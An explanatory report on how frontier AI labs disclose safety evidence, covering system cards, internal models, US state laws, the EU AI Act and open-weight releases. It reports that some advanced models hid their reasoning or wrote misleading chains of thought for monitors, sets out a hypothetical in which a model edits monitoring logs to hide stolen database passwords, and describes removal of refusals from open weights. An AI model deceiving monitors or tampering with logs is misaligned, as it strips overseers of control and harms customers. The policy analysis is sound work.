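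### System cards and risk reports

Labs put most of their safety evidence in system cards, which some call model cards. According to *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026), these typically cover a model's capabilities, uses and safeguards, and the lab's internal rules. Leading labs now routinely report scores on SWE-Bench Pro, which tests programming on real software projects, and RE-Bench, which tests whether a model can do the engineering work of AI research. Heron's card might report those scores, then explain how testers tried to get help with a weapon, how often Heron deceived them, and what the lab changed as a result.

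In 2026 some labs also disclosed how they used their own models. Charnock and colleagues give several examples of a kind that OpenAI's GPT-4 report did not include. Anthropic reported that its staff were on average about four times as productive with Claude Mythos Preview, and that it had set aside 24 hours to stress-test the model's alignment before using it widely inside the company. OpenAI reported that its researchers had used Codex, its coding agent, to monitor and debug a training run for Codex itself.

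A long system card can still omit basic facts. Amazon, Google, Midjourney, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI earned no points in the 2025 index for information about the model itself, such as its size and design. Labs also describe risks and safeguards differently, which makes their cards hard to compare. Free Systems' website *Model Cards* turns the documents into trading cards so that readers can compare the safety evidence for different models and spot gaps.

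In 2025, some labs released models before publishing the documentation, or never published it. Google released Gemini 2.5 well before its model card and technical report, and British lawmakers questioned whether the company had broken public commitments to publish them. Meta never released a technical report for Llama 4, although anyone could download the model's weights. Stanford HAI found that xAI and Midjourney had shared no information about their models' risks or what they had done to reduce them. Only four of the 13 flagship models in the index, those from AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI, earned the point for testing risks before release and reporting the results at release.

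Anthropic also publishes risk reports, which can cover several models at once. The August 2026 report has a public version and a longer private one, and METR read both. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had on July 15 were low. But METR thought those models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research.

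The public version also sounded more certain than the private one. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the public version described AI as making Anthropic's research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic gave a best estimate of just under two and wrote that the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of Anthropic's main indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. The public statement was consistent with the private estimate, but readers could not tell how close the estimate was to two or how unsure Anthropic was that the true figure was below two.

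### Models that stay inside the lab

Labs normally publish a system card when they release a model to the public, by which time they may have been using it internally for months. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) compares pre-release testing to crash tests for cars and choking tests for toys. Such tests work well for products that mainly endanger their buyers, but an AI model can do damage before it has any customers. Charnock and colleagues warn that a misaligned model doing AI research inside a lab could manipulate safety studies, put weaknesses into code, or corrupt the next model's training data.

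Labs now rely on their own models for much more of this work, and outsiders often do not know what protections are in place. Gioino (2026), in *'We can't trust them completely'*, reported that researchers Alan Chan and Sam Manning believed labs had often not deployed safeguards for internal use.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) provides the best public measurement of the difference between internal and public models. METR's staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR published a chart of AECI scores for public models and unreleased internal versions. The AECI is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, in which the research group Epoch AI combines scores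 on many benchmarks into one number so that people can compare models tested on different benchmarks.

*If it's not safe for the public*, a November 2026 post by Brinton on the forum LessWrong, uses METR's chart to compare Anthropic's internal and public models day by day. From late February to late September 2026, the internal models were ahead by about 5 points on average, or 5.4 after allowing for a period when Anthropic withdrew its public model Fable. METR dated each internal model from the day most employees could use it, so the calculation leaves out any earlier time when only a small team had access.

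How much 5 points matters depends on how fast scores rise. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), a comment on the same chart, estimates that Anthropic's scores have recently risen by about 29 points a year. At that rate, 5 points is about nine weeks of progress. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) provides a rough check using Epoch's original index, on which the best open-weight models trail the best closed ones by an average of 8 points, or about four months. At that rate, 5 points is about two and a half months.

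Nine weeks now represents more progress than it used to, because Anthropic is improving its models faster. METR estimated that AECI scores since October 2025 had risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). At the old pace, the same 5 points would have taken about four months. The gap also varies. According to dprkay, two of the internal models on METR's chart were less than 2 points ahead of public models from the same dates. By early December, the gap was wider than Brinton's average. Lifland (2026), in *Seth Lifland's Shortform*, noted that Anthropic had mentioned an internal model with a score of 186.3, while the best public model, Fable 5.2, had 179.4. The difference of 6.9 points is about 12 weeks of progress at the recent rate.

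Outsiders can check only part of this. Anthropic could redact any non-public information in METR's report, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. It told METR that the cuts were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could still publish its main conclusions, and it listed the important kinds of evidence it could not discuss. Anthropic has also begun to publish some of its own figures. *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* covers how much of Anthropic's research AI leads, how well the company oversees its agents, and how it divides its computing power. Anthropic says it plans to give outside evaluators from several organisations access to its internal systems and data.

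In *AI employees sound alarm*, a November report for Axios, Mills (2026) describes a much larger gap. Drawing on more than two dozen sources, Mills reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had unreleased models "far more powerful" than their public ones, and that many employees no longer believed the companies could release them safely. Mills also reported that some of the most advanced models had hidden their reasoning or written misleading chains of thought to satisfy the people monitoring them. Staff were debating whether to keep future models for internal use only, and some wanted the companies to stop training new ones.

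"Far more powerful" is hard to reconcile with nine to twelve weeks of progress. METR's chart stops in September, so it would not include the newest models. A benchmark index may also miss the abilities that impressed the staff. For example, Mills writes that a mathematician at Anthropic used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous problems in mathematics. But the sources are anonymous, and nobody outside the companies can test most of the models they describe.

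Keeping these models internal would protect the public from some kinds of misuse, but the most capable systems would then have no outside users to notice their faults, and possibly no system card. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Brinton would restrict labs to publicly released models in their own research, and *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models* (Patel, 2026) makes a similar proposal.

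### What labs could disclose about internal use

Charnock and colleagues propose a less drastic remedy, that labs regularly report on the models they use for sensitive internal work, such as AI research, safety testing and running their own computer systems. The reports would also cover models that are available to the public. If Heron writes the code that trains its successor, its mistakes matter just as much if customers can also chat with it.

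Their proposal covers four subjects. For each one, they describe how disclosure could backfire and how a lab might limit the harm.

| Subject | What the lab would report | What could go wrong | How to limit the harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | How internal models relate to public ones, where they are much stronger, how they score on tests of AI research, and what share of internal computing they use | Rivals learn the lab's strategy or speed up to keep pace; frequent testing is expensive | Tell regulators first and the public later; publish summaries of computing use |
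| Usage | What tasks the models do, how long they work without human direction, and how many changes to the training process a human expert reviews | Rivals copy the lab's methods; light oversight attracts criticism | Publish a broad summary and give details to trusted outsiders |
| Safety mitigations | What safeguards exist, how the lab has tried to defeat them, and how models score on tests for misalignment | Attackers, or the models themselves, learn how to evade the safeguards | Describe training methods publicly but share details of monitoring through secure channels |
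| Governance | Who has access, which uses the lab forbids, how it responds to worrying behaviour, and how often it reviews its rules | Labs avoid looking for problems they would have to report, or excuse their practices by pointing to a worse rival | Publish summaries and let outsiders review the details in confidence |

Some of these risks justify secrecy better than others. A description of a monitoring system could help someone defeat it, and news that a lab has shifted its computing power to internal research could push rivals to do the same. Avoiding embarrassment is a much weaker reason, because regulators need to know when a safeguard is weak. Charnock and colleagues largely agree, and argue that labs benefit from finding such problems early. They cite David Rein, a METR researcher who spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found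 several new weaknesses.

For labs that will not disclose everything at once, the proposal picks out four priorities:

- which worrying behaviours the lab monitors, and what it plans to do if it sees them
- how its internal models' abilities differ from those of its public models
- what safeguards apply to the internal models
- what share of changes to the training process a human expert reviews, and how

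Charnock and colleagues propose that labs report every 90 days, or sooner if their use of internal models changes significantly. They prefer this to adding a section to system cards, because a card describes one release and may miss research that never leads to a product. The extra work might be modest, since California and New York already require confidential quarterly summaries of the risks from internal use.

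The main weakness of the proposal is that a lab could understate what its internal models do, and outsiders could not easily check. Charnock and colleagues think labs have only weak incentives to mislead, because regulators could later hold them to what they wrote. But that threat only deters a lab that expects the truth to come out. Letting outsiders examine the models is a stronger check, and labs have started to allow it. In 2026 METR published the first assessment of internal risks to cover several companies, after studying the strongest internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI.

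## What does the law require labs to disclose?

For years, labs in the United States and Europe largely decided for themselves how much safety evidence to publish. The EU began to require some disclosure in August 2025, and California followed in January 2026. Similar laws take effect in New York and Illinois on January 1, 2027. Labs had already promised governments they would do much of what these laws require.

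### From pledges to statutes

In July 2023 seven companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, made voluntary commitments at the White House. They promised to have their own staff and outside experts search new models for dangers, to share what they learned about risks with governments and one another, and to publish a report on each significant new model they released to the public. Each report would cover the model's abilities, limits and safety tests. The commitments set no penalty for breaking them.

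At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish safety frameworks by the next summit, in February 2025. A safety framework describes which risks a lab considers intolerable, how it will measure them, and what it will do if a model gets too close to posing them. The companies could keep details private if publishing them would increase risk or reveal more commercial secrets than the public benefit justified. They were still supposed to share more with trusted bodies, such as their home governments.

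Labs kept these promises unevenly. Google, for example, released Gemini 2.5 well before it published the model's documentation. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, gives this unevenness as a reason for legislating. It says the major developers have made frameworks standard practice, but finds that "not all developers are providing reporting that is consistent and sufficient".

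### Three state laws on one pattern

Before SB 53, California's legislature passed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, as Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) recounts. He then asked for the expert report by Bommasani, Singer and colleagues. They recommended public disclosure, outside risk assessments, whistleblower protection and a system for reporting incidents. They also pointed to the tobacco industry, whose own research had shown the dangers of smoking long before the public saw it. SB 53 made parts of the report law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025), and Newsom signed it in September 2025.

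The law covers anyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 calculations. Most of its duties fall on "large" developers, those with revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Only a handful of models exceed the computing threshold today, but analysts expect about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*.

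California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework that covers ten subjects, including how they secure their model weights and how they manage risks from models they use internally. They must follow the framework, and the state can fine them if they don't. Because developers decide most of what they promise in the framework, the threat of fines gives them a reason to promise less or make vaguer promises.

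When a developer releases a new model, it must also publish a transparency report. Some of the required contents are trivial, such as the developer's web address and the languages the model supports. Large developers must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. A system card can serve as the report. SB 53 does not require labs to disclose computing power or energy use, two of the subjects on which the Foundation Model Transparency Index found them most secretive. A separate California law requires developers to post documentation about their training data.

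The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* copies much of this almost word for word. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on March 27, 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The act gives labs 72 hours to report a serious incident, compared with 15 days in California, and creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services to receive the reports. Large developers must also tell that office who owns them.

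Illinois followed with SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which became law on July 6, 2026. Its main addition is a yearly independent audit, which neither of the other states requires, as Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* points out. The duties to publish a framework and hire an auditor begin in 2028, a year after the rest of the law takes effect.

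### The EU rules

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, covers providers that place general-purpose AI models, such as large language models, on the European market. Every provider must publish a summary of the content it used for training. Models trained with more than 10^25 calculations, a tenth of the American threshold, are presumed to pose "systemic risk". Their providers must also assess and reduce those risks and report serious incidents to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises them.

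The Act sets out these duties in general terms, and a Code of Practice published in July 2025 fills in the details. Signing the Code is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign must show in some other way that it complies with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed in 2025. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

Signatories give the AI Office their full safety framework and, by the time a high-risk model reaches the market, a detailed report on that model. They need to publish only summaries of these documents, and only where that is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. The summaries can leave out sensitive commercial information.

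| | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York) | SB 315 (Illinois) | EU AI Act and Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers of models above 10^26 calculations; most duties only above $500 million in revenue | The same, if the model is developed, deployed or operating in New York | The same as California | Providers of general-purpose models on the EU market; more duties above 10^25 calculations |
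| What the public gets | Safety framework; report on each new model | The same | The same, plus a summary and redacted copy of each audit | Summary of training content; summaries of safety documents where necessary |
| What only authorities get | Incident reports; summaries of risks from internal use | The same, plus details of ownership | The same as New York | Full framework and model report; incident reports; technical documents on request |
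| Incident deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Permitted redactions | Trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety, national security, other legal duties | The same | The same | Public summaries can omit commercial secrets and details that would weaken safeguards |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | The same as New York | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
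| In effect | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027; frameworks and audits in 2028 | August 2, 2025; fines from August 2, 2026 |

All three states shorten the deadline to 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. For a lab with $50 billion in annual revenue, California's maximum fine for one violation is $1 million, while the EU's is $1.5 billion.

### The White House Accord

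The federal government has relied on voluntary commitments. On September 29, 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for AI). *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes the accord as a one-page pact calling for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent oversight by company boards. President Trump called it "morally binding", while Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it only "a start".

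The companies have since agreed to deadlines. Each is to have an internal safety team and an outside auditor by December 31, 2026, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The standards for their internal controls and the dates for board reviews are due in January, according to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. The companies will therefore hire auditors before anyone has settled the standards the auditors are supposed to check.

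The 2023 pledges were mainly about testing models and publishing the results. The Accord puts more weight on internal and external checks on companies. This could matter more, since an auditor can see things a company would leave out of a report. But the Accord is voluntary, so a company that dismissed its auditor would break no law.

The government has also been secretive about its own arrangements with labs. An executive order of June 2, 2026 led to a voluntary framework for reviewing frontier models, and the administration kept the framework confidential. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) asked Trump in September to publish it. A government has good reasons to keep a model's weaknesses private, but those reasons are much less convincing when applied to the rules of the review.

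### An incident inside a lab

Suppose the lab that makes Heron is a large developer with offices in California and New York and customers in Illinois and Europe. Staff in both offices are building Heron 2, which the lab has not released but uses for its own research. On March 1, 2027, an engineer discovers that Heron 2 has been editing the logs that the lab's monitoring system reads. It was hiding that it had copied passwords for a customer's database. Nobody has been hurt, and the behaviour did not occur in a test designed to provoke it.

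The lab first has to decide whether an event is a "critical safety incident", which the three states define in the same narrow way. Theft of the weights or loss of control of a model counts only if it results in death or injury. Harm from a "catastrophic risk" also counts, but that generally means more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

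Heron 2's behaviour could qualify only under the remaining part of the definition, which covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring. Even then, the deception must show "materially increased catastrophic risk". A lab could honestly conclude that a few stolen passwords don't meet that standard, and then it would have nothing to report. If it decides on March 1 that they do, the information reaches outsiders on this schedule:

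| When | Who finds out | What they receive |
|---|---|---|
| By March 4, 2027 | New York's new office; Illinois's emergency management agency and attorney general | The date, why the incident qualifies, and a "short and plain" description |
| By March 16, 2027 | California's Office of Emergency Services | The same |
| With the next quarterly summary | All three states | A summary of any new assessment of risks from internal use |
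| January 2028 | The governors and legislatures of California and New York | The incident, as part of anonymous combined data |
| January 2029 | The governor and legislature of Illinois | The same |

New York's law would not cover Heron 2 if the lab had built and run it entirely elsewhere. Crowell & Moring say these laws apply to any developer whose models are available to users in the three states, but an unreleased model has no such users.

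In Europe, the lab might not have to report anything. The AI Act's duties apply to models on the market, and its preamble excludes models used purely for internal processes, unless they are essential to providing a product or service or affect people's rights. A regulator could argue that a model used to help build the lab's products is essential to them. If Heron 2 were already on sale in Europe, the lab would have to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving it to the AI Office within five days under the Code.

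None of these regimes requires the lab to tell the public about the incident when it happens. All three states exempt the incident reports and the summaries of internal risk from public-records requests. If the lab released Heron 2 that summer, it would have to publish summaries of its catastrophic-risk assessments, which might or might not mention the incident. OpenAI published far more about the Hugging Face attack than the state laws would have required.

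### How close the law comes to the records

In this example, no state automatically receives Heron 2's agent transcript, the edited logs or the messages in which staff discussed what to do. This fits the common complaint that these laws make labs write documents about their conduct but not hand over the underlying records. The complaint is mostly right about what labs must publish and what the states routinely collect, but less accurate about auditors, whistleblowers and the EU.

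The states' rules on keeping records add little. A lab that redacts a published document must keep the removed information for five years and explain the redaction as far as it safely can. This preserves the full document but not necessarily the transcripts and test results behind it. Privacy law can even require a lab to delete conversation logs.

The rule against misleading statements is more promising. All three states prohibit a developer from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless it acted reasonably and in good faith. An attorney general who sued over a false statement would presumably demand the internal records that showed it was false. But somebody would first need a reason to suspect the lab, and a carefully worded statement could withstand a lawsuit. Anthropic's public claim that AI had not yet doubled the speed of its research probably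 would.

Illinois comes closest among the states. Its auditors can see everything "reasonably necessary" for their work, including unredacted versions of published documents. They check whether a lab has followed the law's rules on frameworks and disclosure. If a lab's framework promised that a person would review every alert about an internal model, an auditor could hardly check this without seeing the alerts, and perhaps the transcripts that triggered them. Auditors do not have to judge whether the framework is good, so a lab with an undemanding framework could pass easily.

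The law also lets a lab make auditors work on its premises, restrict their notes and bind them to confidentiality. Similar conditions have caused disputes over what evaluators may publish. The lab chooses and pays the auditor, although neither may have a financial stake in the other and the fee can't depend on the findings. The lab publishes a redacted copy of the audit report and sends the state the same copy. SB 315 allows the redactions even if officials ask to see the report, so the auditor can see more than the state that required the audit.

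New York's original RAISE bill would have let the public see a redacted version of a lab's safety protocol and let the attorney general obtain the full one, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. The final act, which lawmakers brought closer to California's law, does not give the attorney general that right.

The EU gives its regulator the most information about models. Under the Code, a lab's report on a high-risk model includes at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. For an agent, a sample could be the transcript of a whole run. Random sampling prevents the lab from picking its most flattering examples, and the AI Office can ask for more samples. After a serious incident, the lab must also describe, as far as it can, what the model produced and which inputs led to it. The Act lets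 the Commission demand documents and test a model directly. These disclosures include parts of the actual record, but they go to the regulator and not to the public.

### What employees can tell the authorities

An employee may be the only person who knows that a record exists and wants an outsider to see it. SB 53 bars developers from punishing certain employees for taking information to the state attorney general or federal authorities, or using contracts to stop them from doing so. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the lab's activities pose a "specific and substantial" danger from a catastrophic risk, or that the lab has broken the law. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates on the investigation to the person who used it.

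In California courts, once an employee shows that whistleblowing probably contributed to a dismissal, the lab must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the employee anyway. Illinois's act copies the basic protections and the anonymous channel, but not this rule on proof. The RAISE Act has no whistleblower protections, a difference also noted in the Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026).

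California and Illinois give the new protections only to employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. If the engineer who caught Heron 2 normally maintained the lab's servers, she might not be covered. California's general whistleblower law would still protect her if she reported that the lab had broken the law, for instance by missing the deadline. It might not protect her if she reported a danger that broke no rule, which was the problem the 2024 "right to warn" letter described.

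The new protections in California and Illinois cover reports to officials and within the company. They don't cover going to journalists as a last resort, which the letter's signatories had also wanted protected. The EU's whistleblower directive, which covers breaches of the AI Act, can protect people who go public if the authorities don't act or the danger is imminent.

### Is the restraint justified?

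Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* says California is starting with structured transparency to build the evidence for later regulation, without halting a valuable technology. A less strict law also had a political advantage, since California's governor had already vetoed a stricter bill. A small state office could not read millions of agent transcripts, so a good summary might be more useful to it than a full archive.

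Another reason California's legislature gave for keeping the reports confidential was that making them public could threaten public safety or interfere with the response to an incident. If Heron 2 had found a way around a monitoring system that other labs also used, an immediate public account could help someone repeat the method. Labs might also report borderline incidents more readily if their reports did not automatically become news.

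A lab's own summaries are weak evidence for writing later rules, because the lab decides whether an incident is serious enough to report and how to describe it. In California, a lab can also replace the quarterly schedule for summaries of internal risk with another "reasonable" one of its choosing, while New York's office has to agree to a change. The annual reports won't do much to correct this. The laws cover so few labs that a detailed description would often reveal which one was involved, so an anonymous version will probably have to be vague.

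Safety is a good reason to keep some records from the public, but not to give Illinois officials a redacted audit report, since the states already trust the same officials with confidential incident reports. A state could require labs to preserve the transcripts behind every reported incident and let a few officials inspect them on the lab's premises, under the restrictions that Illinois applies to auditors. This would take labs some time and create some risk of leaks, but the state could then check a lab's summary against what the model did. New York may be able to move toward this without a new law, because the RAISE Act lets its new office consider requiring more information after an incident.

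## Should model weights be published?

The laws in California, New York, Illinois and the EU neither require nor forbid labs to publish model weights, so each lab mostly decides for itself. Unlike a safety policy, which a lab can revise later, weights can never be taken back once published, and the lab gives up most of its control over how people use the model.

### What publishing weights allows

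If Heron's lab published the weights, a hospital could run Heron on its own computers without sending patients' notes to the lab. A university could train it further on a language the lab had ignored. Researchers could study the calculations inside the model, which they can't see through an API, and check the lab's claims about how the model behaves.

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani et al., 2024) describes two less obvious benefits of publishing weights. Labs regularly retire closed models, so scientists may be unable to repeat earlier experiments on them, while a downloaded copy keeps working. Publishing weights also spreads power, because anyone with the skills can change what the model refuses to discuss, which only the lab can do with a closed model.

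The main drawback is that release is permanent. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) noted that weights usually fit in less than 256 gigabytes, and that people can share the files easily and without a trace. If Heron's lab found a serious flaw after release, it could publish a corrected version, but it could not recall the old copies or make sure they were all updated, as the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) points out. The lab could ask the companies that host models for customers to drop the old version, but this would not affect copies on private computers.

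A lab cannot take back model weights once it has published them, but if it withholds them it can still publish later. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, treat this asymmetry as a defining feature of open-weight risk. They work for Concordia AI, a safety organisation, and Z.AI, the Chinese company that makes the open-weight GLM models. The asymmetry is a good reason to wait when the risks are unclear. It can't settle whether to publish, because it applies equally on every future date, and a lab that always followed it would never publish.

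### Bostrom on openness

In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), the philosopher Nick Bostrom made an early attempt to work out the long-term effects of openness, mainly that of labs publishing their code and ideas as they go. He expected this to do good in the short run because more people could use the technology cheaply.

His main worry was about the final stages of a race to build superintelligent AI. If every lab has the same algorithms, labs differ only in their computing power and data, so more of them will be close to the lead. Suppose the leading lab has a working system but needs six more months to make it safe. It can wait if it is a year ahead, but if it is only a month ahead, waiting will let a less careful lab overtake it. The same applies to any safety measure that makes a system slower or weaker.

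Bostrom also saw a political benefit in a closer race, since a small group would be less likely to monopolise advanced AI. But if attack is much easier than defence, spreading the technology widely is dangerous. He imagined a microorganism that is cheap to engineer but ruinously expensive to guard against. If enough independent groups could make it, one eventually would. He concluded that openness about safety methods and goals was probably good, while openness about code, science and possibly capabilities might not be.

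A rival who downloads Heron's weights gets a finished model to use and build on, but learns much less about how to make the next one. Bostrom's worry about races therefore applies more to research records than to weights, and the reverse is true of his worry about attackers.

Later writers have mostly argued about attackers. The case against publishing a particular model depends on four claims:

1. The model would give real help to people who want to do harm.
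2. Its safeguards would not survive release.
3. Defenders could not adapt in time.
4. Wrongdoers could not get comparable help elsewhere.

If any of these is false for some kind of harm, the argument fails for that harm. Even if all four are true, the lab still has to weigh the harm against the benefits of release.

### Does the model help wrongdoers?

In early 2024 there was little evidence that publishing model weights would help people carry out biological attacks or cyberattacks. Kapoor and colleagues cited two studies in which language models gave people no significant advantage over the internet in finding the information needed for a biological attack. They noted that information might not be the main obstacle to such an attack. They also knew of no evidence that criminals had used open-weight models to automate the search for software flaws.

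For hacking, newer tests have superseded that evidence. In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported on GLM-5.2, which had the strongest hacking skills of any open-weight model it had tested by then. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes a simulated attack on a company's network, with 32 steps that would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 matched Claude Opus 4.6, a leading closed model from February, up to step 11 and then stalled. The network had no active defenders, so a real attack would be harder.

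In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reported a more worrying result with GLM-5.3. Mozilla publishes security fixes for its Firefox browser before they reach users. The model turned such fixes into working attacks on six Firefox releases, for roughly $1,000 each.

Tse and colleagues argue that the largest models need so much hardware and expertise that misuse will be concentrated among well-resourced groups. That is true of people who want to run a model privately, but anyone else can rent access from a hosting company. AISI estimated that one long attempt at a simulated attack with GLM-5.2 cost about $46. A hosting company could at least notice a customer attempting an attack and cut them off.

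### Do safeguards survive release?

A lab that offers Heron through an API can train it to refuse dangerous requests, check what goes in and comes out, watch for suspicious patterns and ban users. Of these safeguards, only the trained refusals are part of the weights, and further training can remove them. Even harmless customisation sometimes weakens them. Most people couldn't remove the refusals themselves, but one skilled team can do it and post the altered model for everyone.

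The second key update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* found that people had already modified numerous open-weight models to carry out harmful tasks or disable safeguards. Some models had few safeguards to disable. According to The Decoder, when British and American government testers examined Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, it helped with offensive hacking without refusing.

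The most promising way to make published weights safer is to leave dangerous material out of the training data, since nobody can reactivate knowledge that a model never had. Tse and colleagues cite studies in which models trained on filtered data resisted harmful retraining far better than models given safeguards after training, and did no worse on unrelated tasks. But a filtered model can still use dangerous information that someone gives it, for instance through a search tool. Researchers also don't yet know which training texts produce which abilities. Filtering probably works better against biological misuse than against hacking, because repairing software takes much the same knowledge as breaking into it.

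Closed models have weak safeguards too. Kapoor and colleagues point out that customers have removed protections from closed models through the labs' customisation services. The fair comparison is therefore between closed models with imperfect safeguards and open models with almost none. The difference still matters, because a lab can repair a closed model's safeguards when it sees them fail.

### Can defenders adapt in time?

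Supporters of open weights argue that defenders benefit at least as much as attackers. A company can run an open-weight model on its own network, adapt it and search for weaknesses without needing a lab's permission. Defenders also have better access to their own systems than attackers do.

Defenders usually get a head start as well. AISI describes the gap between closed and open-weight models as preparation time, in which defenders can use the best closed models before similar abilities become available without safeguards. Labs can lengthen this time by releasing a model in stages, as OpenAI did with GPT-2. Z.AI let vetted security partners test GLM-5.3 first, then widened access, and published the weights last. But a head start has limits. In the Firefox attacks, users were exposed because they had not yet received fixes that Mozilla had already written.

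Some harms, such as fake sexual images, are much harder to defend against. Kapoor and colleagues found that open-weight image models had made this problem considerably worse. People can adapt these models to depict a specific person, and many run on a laptop or phone. Nobody can remove the models from circulation, even if platforms take down the pictures.

The risk could be worse in biology. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, worries in the company's statement on open weights that a capable model could help someone quickly turn a virus into a pandemic weapon, while defending against it would take years even in the best case. Bostrom's microorganism example raises the same concern. Amodei's worry is still a forecast, and he says rigorous testing should settle such questions.

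### Marginal risk

Marginal risk is the harm that releasing a model adds beyond what people could already do with closed models, other open-weight models or older tools. It can be small even when the model is dangerous. By January 2025, there was broad agreement that marginal risk was the right way to judge openness, according to the *International AI Safety Report*.

Kapoor and colleagues turned the idea into a test with six steps. An analyst identifies the threat and who is behind it, then establishes how large the risk already is and what defences exist. The analyst then presents evidence that open models add to the risk, estimates how easily new defences could reduce it, and states the assumptions and uncertainties. They applied the test to seven studies of misuse and found six incomplete. On their own, those six studies did not show that open models had increased the risk, though they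 were not necessarily wrong.

The US Commerce Department took a similar view in a July 2024 report that President Biden had ordered. It found too little evidence to justify restricting open weights at that time, and recommended that the government monitor the risks and prepare to act if they grew.

The test has weaknesses, some of which Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge. It does not weigh harms against benefits, and it cannot account for dangers that nobody has thought of. A series of releases can also pass one by one even if their combined effect would look alarming. If each of twenty releases raised the risk of some attack by 2% over the one before, no single release would seem important, but the risk would end up almost 50% higher. For this reason, Tse and colleagues recommend that developers periodically review the cumulative effect.

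The most important choice is which baseline to compare an open-weight model against. Tse and colleagues would apply the strictest checks to open-weight models that surpass the best closed ones, and lighter checks to models well below them. That seems too lenient. Criminals can't freely use the best closed model, because its lab monitors how it is used. A weaker open-weight model might still be the first of its strength that anyone can use without safeguards, so a better baseline is the strongest model that criminals can already run unsupervised.

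### The letters of summer 2026

The dispute became political in July 2026. On July 22, Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reported that both labs were warning policymakers about powerful open-weight models. Some US officials were reportedly considering banning American companies from using Chinese open-weight models.

Two days later a group of technology companies published an open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (Microsoft, 2026). It argues that open weights lower costs, increase competition and free customers from dependence on one supplier. It concedes that developers cannot control weights once they are released, but says defenders need models as capable as the attackers'. It also warns that a few closed models would be single points of failure, with faults that outsiders might not detect. It asks the government to widen access to computing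 power, fund shared datasets and testing tools, and avoid "premature restrictions".

By early August the letter had 235 signatories, according to Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026). They included Nvidia, Meta and Amazon. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) reported that Google and OpenAI joined over the first weekend, though both sell mostly closed models. The letter does not say that labs should publish every model, so OpenAI's signature conflicts less with its earlier warnings than it may seem to.

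Anthropic did not sign the letter. In its reply on July 27, Amodei wrote that the company had never advocated a ban, and called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities "a public good". He argued that a ban on their use by US businesses would do little about misuse, because terrorists are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses. He asked for limits on chip sales to China, action against large-scale distillation, and mandatory safety tests for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed. He rejected the letter's suggestion that wide access necessarily favours defenders, and thought the opposite at least as likely.

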